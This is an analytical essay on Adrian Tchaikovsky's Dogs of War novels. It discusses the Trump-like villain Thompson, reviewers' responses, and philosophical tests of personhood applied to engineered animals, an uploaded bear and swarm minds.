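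When the plan reaches Mars, the Bioforms of Hell City have to choose a side, a choice that a Collar would take away from them. One NetGalley reviewer describes Thompson's opponents as a coalition of individuals "whose legal status is dubious at best". They include a bear without a body, a swarm that governments regard as a terrorist, and a drug addict who wanted nothing to do with any of it. After talking one another into helping, they thwart Thompson in the last act, even though he can command more people.

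Honey and Thompson both use other people's heads. Honey is physically inside Jimmy's skull and can sometimes move his limbs, while Thompson can control Carole from across a room. When Honey takes over without asking, she does to Jimmy's arm what the Collar does to Carole. But Honey needs somewhere to exist, whereas Thompson only needs people to work for him. Jimmy can also still complain, and Honey has to put up with it, so she has every reason to seek his agreement, but Thompson has made sure he never needs Carole's.

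### Thompson and Donald Trump

Thompson reminded nearly every reviewer of Trump. The reviewer in *Books* insisted, with heavy irony, that Thompson resembles no existing politician, "no siree". GeekDad (2021) called the book a well-measured and accurate assessment of Trump's rise, and said the Bioforms' struggle echoed the Black Lives Matter movement. The British edition came out the day after Trump's supporters stormed the United States Capitol, which encouraged the comparison with Trump.

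When Runalong the Shelves asked why the villain had to reflect "our least favourite US President", Tchaikovsky agreed that Trump was "in there". But he said that Trump's prominence hides how common these personality traits are, and that others have profited from what Honey calls "game and metagame". He worried about how easily human nature can be "hacked", like an unprotected computer, even without the novel's implants.

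The metaphor is vivid but risky, because it blurs the difference between a voter and Carole. A man who believes a demagogue's lies has been badly treated, but he can still hear the other side and change his mind, and we can hold him to account if he joins a mob. If demagogues hacked their followers, nobody could blame the followers for anything, and there would be little point in arguing with them. Thompson seems to see the difference himself, since he wants Collars even though he is very good at manipulating crowds.

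Reviewers disagreed about whether the portrait of Thompson makes for a good novel. *The Times*, as quoted by the bookseller Abbey's, called the dissection of his appeal "the thoughtful highlight of this unashamedly thrilling escapade". Track of Words' reviewer found him horrifying and yet "somehow pitiful", which suggests he is more than a caricature. A reader on NetGalley hated the chapters about him but blamed the timing, and wondered about trying the book again once Trump had faded from memory.

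The most detailed criticism comes from the NetGalley reviewer who disliked the ending and suspected haste. The reviewer gave the book six out of ten and praised the effort to write more than a parody, but thought this effort had tied the novel to the "now" at the expense of the plot and the characters' motives. The book seemed to the reviewer more a political statement than a science fiction novel, with only a thin layer of science. The reviewer also borrowed Jimmy's vocabulary to say that the final revelations "suck".

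Tchaikovsky's point about widespread traits answers part of this criticism, since a novel about a recurring type of politician should date more slowly than one about a single president, but it doesn't address the complaint about the plot. As for haste, he told Nield that the book "jumped to the top of the queue" of what he was writing, though he attributed this to the dream rather than the news. The complaint about motives is more justified for the other characters than for Thompson, whom readers see mostly through an assistant for whom understanding him too well would be risky. Yon thought the ending fast and effective, and did not mind that it was generally clear whose side to be on.

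## Which engineered minds count as persons

Collaring wrongs a dog in the way Honey describes only if the dog is a person, meaning roughly someone with a claim to run their own life. Honey is easy to accept as a person, but the reasons for accepting her may not apply to the novel's other minds, which include a swarm, a mind spread over several human bodies, and bears that are little more than animals.

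### Six kinds of mind

Nield asked Tchaikovsky how he kept track of everybody's modifications. Tchaikovsky said they fall into "a fairly small number of categories" and listed Bioforms on Earth, Bioforms and humaniforms on Mars, the security bears, Bees and HumOS. He did not mention uploads, presumably because he still thinks of Honey as a bear.

Rex, Dragon and the original Honey are animals with rebuilt bodies and brains. Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin (2024), in *Re-evaluating the agency of non-human subjects in Adrian Tchaikovsky's Dogs of War*, list some of their specifications. Rex can lift well over a ton and has a surgeon's control of his muscles, and Dragon is a twenty-foot mix of anole, monitor lizard and chameleon. Their implants can reward or restrain them, but they think with living brains, as does Jimmy, an engineered human. The security bears are animals controlled by a chip. Honey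 on Mars is a bear's mind running on digital storage.

The two Distributed Intelligences are Bees, made of insects that hatch from accelerated pupae, and HumOS, made of human bodies. Maria Hellene, a character in *Dogs of War*, hides what she is and passes as human. The reviewer for the online magazine Strange Horizons describes her as a sentient android, but she is apparently one of HumOS's bodies. If so, she is flesh and blood, and her secret is that she shares a mind with others.

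Strictly, an artificial intelligence is a mind that people have built as a program or a machine, and none of these quite fits. The upload is digital, but it comes from a brain that grew inside a bear. Bees is the closest, because no natural swarm has a mind like hers and engineers designed the links that make it possible, though every unit is still a living insect. A looser definition would include any intelligence that somebody made. Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Dogs of War Series*, a page on his website, uses the phrase "artificial intellect" for the first book's subject, and that covers Rex too. This looser usage can mislead, because people reasonably wonder whether a program feels anything. Rex has a dog's nervous system, so there is little doubt that he can feel pain.

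### The trial and what followed

Bioforms at first had no legal standing, which was part of their appeal to Murray, the squad's master. He points out that they have no rights because they are not human. Breeding a new one costs less than training and equipping a soldier, and a dead dog leaves no grieving relatives.

Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin argue that Murray and his employers treat Bioforms as "disposable bodies". The phrase comes from the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who used it for people whom Western culture had ranked below its ideal of the human. Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin blame transhumanism, the movement for improving human beings through technology, for extending this ranking to engineered animals. The phrase fits Murray's attitude very well, but their case against transhumanism is less convincing. The Transhumanist Declaration of 1998 supports the well-being of all sentient beings,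 including animals and artificial minds, and Murray's motive is a contractor's wish to keep costs down.

When the massacres in Campeche become public, Murray goes on trial and the court has to decide what to do about Rex. Both the article and the Strange Horizons review name the court as the International Court of Justice. But in a passage the review quotes, the lawyer Keram John Aslan tells Rex that he works for the International Criminal Court, the one that tries individuals. Looking at Rex's face, Aslan thinks a court set up to punish genocide is about to order one.

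The court can treat Rex as a dangerous weapon and have him decommissioned, or as a living being with a right to life and liberty. A weapon cannot commit a crime, so if Rex is one, all the guilt is Murray's, but the court may still scrap Rex. If he is a person, he may have to answer for the people he killed, but he can also defend himself, and he has a good defence because his implant enforced his orders.

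The best evidence for Rex is that, once Murray's assistant had switched that implant off, he and his squad protected villagers from corporate soldiers who had come to destroy evidence of the atrocities. On another occasion, when the squad met frightened civilians, Honey had held her fire and asked whether being scared was enough to make them enemies. The case for the Bioforms in court is that something that thinks and feels like a human deserves "some sort of basic rights".

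In 2022, New York's highest court considered a similar question and ruled five to two that Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, was not a person who could challenge her confinement. The majority argued, among other things, that legal persons can usually bear duties as well as rights. Rex would meet this standard much better than Happy, because he can understand a law and take the blame for breaking it.

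The case for counting Bioforms as persons depends on their likeness to humans, which can also frighten people. Rex, locked in barracks, notices that the Bioforms frighten the guards most when they talk, and he wonders why they should be more alarming as humans than as dogs. By the time of *Bear Head*, according to SFcrowsnest, politicians and the media on Earth waver between supporting animal rights and fearing the Bioforms. Even animal rights would give Bioforms rather little, because laws for animals mostly protect them from cruelty, and a person also needs to be able to leave a job or criticise a politician.

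Thompson exploits the fear that Bioforms will take people's jobs. That fear fits poorly with the idea that Bioforms are mere animals, since people don't worry about losing office jobs to ordinary animals. A populist can still use both beliefs, because few voters will ask him to reconcile them.

Tchaikovsky has an explanation for why such beliefs last. He told Nield that if people have a convenient reason to put a group "into a lesser category", they can make it do things they would not want "people" to do, then blame it for doing them. He added that humans have always done this to one another, and that he made the Bioforms both animal and person so he could write about the mistreatment of animals and of people together. If he is right, evidence of intelligence will not be enough to win Bioforms equal treatment, because the people who benefit from the lesser category did not base it on evidence.

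In the first book, Honey is a heavily armed bear who wants to be a college professor. By the second, she is an academic, but organisers mostly want her to speak about Bioform rights. Samuel Johnson said in 1763 that a woman preaching was like a dog walking on its hind legs, which is not done well but is surprising to see done at all. Honey speaks very well, but her audiences still seem to come because they are surprised that a bear can do it.

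The people who invite Honey accept her much more as a representative of her kind than as a scholar with views on other subjects. She has to be good company every time because people may judge all Bioforms by her behavior, while nobody thinks less of humanity when a human professor is dull or rude. Rex was under similar pressure, since a bad decision of his could have led to all Bioforms losing their freedom. Honey could decline the invitations, but then somebody less able might speak for Bioforms.

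The Strange Horizons reviewer mentions Sophia, a humanoid robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship in 2017, and doubts that citizenship there guarantees a life of freedom. Honey plainly has a mind but cannot rely on her legal status, whereas Sophia received citizenship with no sign of having a mind.

### Descent, intelligence and choice

Four possible marks of a person give different results for the minds in the novel.

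| Mind | Human descent | Human-level intelligence | Able to choose | A single individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioforms such as Rex | No | Yes | Yes, unless Collared | Yes |
| Humans engineered for Mars | Yes, with additions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security bears | No | Apparently not | Not while the chip works | Yes |
| Honey as an upload | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone copies her |
| Bees | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
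| HumOS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Murray's test for personhood is human descent, which has better defenders than him. It protects babies and people with severe dementia, who might fail a test of intelligence. Bernard Williams argued in "The Human Prejudice" that people need no further excuse for caring especially about their own species. But people can care more about humans and still give rights to others, and Locke had already separated being human from being a person. He retold a story about a parrot in Brazil that answered a prince's questions sensibly, and remarked that people would call it a very rational parrot, not a man. He defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself, so a parrot or a bear could be one.

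Jimmy's iguana DNA makes him an awkward case for this test too. If rights depended on descent, his employer could in principle take his away by modifying him, and would have a financial reason to try.

Honey would pass a test of intelligence, but if more intelligence meant more rights, she would have a better claim to Jimmy's body than Jimmy has. Giving the same rights to every mind above a minimum level avoids that result. But Murray says in the first book that Bees is not much good at abstract thought or strategy, and Bees later lays the foundations of a settlement on another planet. It would be strange if she had acquired a right to life by getting better at planning. A minimum also gives manufacturers a reason to build animals that fall just short of it, which may be why a world that has given rights to Bioforms still employs chipped bears.

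The capacity to choose looks like a more promising test, provided that it measures what a mind could do with its Collar switched off. Otherwise anyone could turn a person into a thing by fitting a Collar, and Carole would have no rights.

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper, the source of the unwilling addict, was mainly about what makes a creature a person. He thought that persons have wishes about their own desires. He used the word "wanton" for a creature that follows its strongest desire without caring which desire that is, and he counted animals and very young children as wantons. Rex struggles against his own need to please, so he is clearly a person by this standard. An ordinary bear is probably a wanton, even with a chip.

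If Tchaikovsky's description of the security bears is accurate, they are not persons. But the novel's characters cannot rely on his description. Anyone who watched Rex kill on command before his implant shut off would probably have called him a leashed animal too. The chip hides the behaviour that would show whether a bear is a person, and the companies that employ the bears have no reason to remove it and find out.

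It also would not follow that they may do as they like with the bears. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. In her review of *Bee Speaker*, Jelic recommends the novel for studying the difference between moral status and moral agency. A being has moral status if its treatment matters for its own sake, and moral agency if it can act on ideas of right and wrong. The bears may well have moral status without moral agency. Using a chip to march a terrified bear towards gunfire would wrong the bear for much the same reason as beating it would.

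An owner could avoid this conclusion by denying that animals feel anything. As a student, Tchaikovsky heard a version of this view in lectures that followed the psychologist B. F. Skinner. He told Nield that it treated animals as "biological robots" and was very convenient for anyone who wants to experiment on them. This is a little unfair to Skinner, who objected more to using feelings to explain what animals do than to the idea that animals have them. But Tchaikovsky is right that research has moved on. His example was crabs, which turn out to have complicated behaviour and social lives that few people had looked for. A few months after the interview, a British law recognised crabs as sentient.

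Tchaikovsky also thinks people can partly understand what another creature's life is like. In 1974, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that no amount of physical knowledge would tell us what it is like to be a bat. In a 2025 interview with John Knych and his science fiction reading group, Tchaikovsky accepted that we can never know for certain, but said that imagination can still supply a sound working hypothesis. He starts from the creature's senses and then asks what it cares about. Such a hypothesis would hardly be enough to convict anyone in court, but it might justify removing a bear's chip.

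### Bees

Bees passes the tests of intelligence and choice, but it is hard to say whether the swarm is one person or several. In *Dogs of War*, someone says the swarm looks like ordinary bees and learns that the correct form is "She, singular". Tchaikovsky was less definite with Nield, calling Bees arguably "a they, who are also feminine".

Tchaikovsky told Knych and the group that science fiction usually gets hive minds wrong by giving them a ruler and a mass of drones. He said people imagine insects this way because human societies are organised like that. In a real colony, he said, every individual contributes to decisions, in "almost a fundamental democracy of ideas". He described Bees as a constant renegotiation of what they are and what they are doing.

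Bees could still count as a person, since some accounts of the human mind describe something similar. David Hume (1739) compared the soul to a republic, which stays the same republic while its members and even its laws change. Bees also has a recognisable personality. One member of the reading group was struck by her habit of communicating in memes of dead birds. If she can hold a conversation and keep a promise, having many bodies seems a poor reason to refuse her rights.

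Rights are harder to apply to a mind spread across many bodies. If each insect had a vote, Bees could win any election by hatching more of them. Giving the whole swarm one vote works until Bees divides between Earth and Mars. She would then seem to need at least two votes, and she could gain more by dividing again. HumOS raises a different problem because each of its bodies is human. By the test of descent, each body is a person, so the death of one is the death of a person, though HumOS might regard it as an injury.

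Governments on Earth do not consider these puzzles. They brand Bees a terrorist, and a botched attempt to destroy her with a virus drives her and HumOS into hiding. A virus was presumably the obvious weapon because Bees can survive the loss of many insects, while an infection might spread through all of them. But the two policies fit together badly, because people use poison and disease against pests, which have no intentions, whereas a terrorist must have political intentions. The authorities credit Bees with enough of a mind to be guilty, but they never give her the kind of hearing that Rex had.

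Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin quote the sociologist Bruno Latour on *Frankenstein*. Latour thought Frankenstein's crime was abandoning his creature, not making it, since the creature became a criminal only after Frankenstein ran away. Bees has a stronger complaint, because humans made her as a weapon and then tried to kill her.

Bees already lives on Mars, and FanFiAddict counts her among its early colonisers. Honey, unlike most, approaches her as a friend, and their contact brings Bees into the fight against Thompson's plan and the rescue of the settlement. The Bioforms of *Dogs of War* had to persuade a court that they deserved to live. Bees has a more practical argument, because the people deciding whether to trust her would have died without her help.

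### Two centuries later

*Bee Speaker* returns to these minds after civilisation on Earth has collapsed. According to Dazzled by Art's *Adrian Tchaikovsky on Children of Time, Dogs of War and the books* (2025), Tchaikovsky says *Bear Head* foreshadowed this collapse. Jelic's 2026 review for the Science Fiction Research Association gives the most detailed account of how the minds have fared. On Earth, nobody trusts anybody, but bunker-dwellers, unarmed villagers, atheist monks, clones, Bioforms and various Distributed Intelligences keep a fragile peace because each has something the others need.

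Human descent offers very little protection there. One group has cut off the arms and legs of its own leader, Josh Griffin III, so he cannot run away, and keeps him attached to a machine that harvests his enriched blood. Braidotti's phrase fits him at least as well as it fits Rex. Jelic finds the humans the least likeable characters in the book and says a reader's sympathy for the Bioforms never wavers.

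The two halves of Bees have also grown apart. The one on Earth has become a tyrant who does whatever she must to survive and control everyone, while the one on Mars has helped build a fairly peaceful society. This is some reason to count them as two persons. Even if they were one person when they divided, it would be unjust to punish the Martian Bees for what the other has done since.

By the end, the humans on Earth realise that they need the Martian Bees to organise their lives and deal with the outside world. Jelic doubts that Bees is a moral agent, and writes that Bees is neither good nor bad, has no empathy or preferences, and "is still not sentient". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the review. The Bees on Earth wants very much to survive, which is a preference, and Jelic says that every character believes they deserve moral consideration. It would be easier to defend a doubt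 about whether Bees has a conscience, because sentience normally means the ability to feel, and a mind could feel and still be ruthless.

Jelic also asks whether the Martian Bees will manipulate humans as the other one did. That is a sensible question about anyone who is about to run a planet, but it would be odd to ask it about something without preferences.
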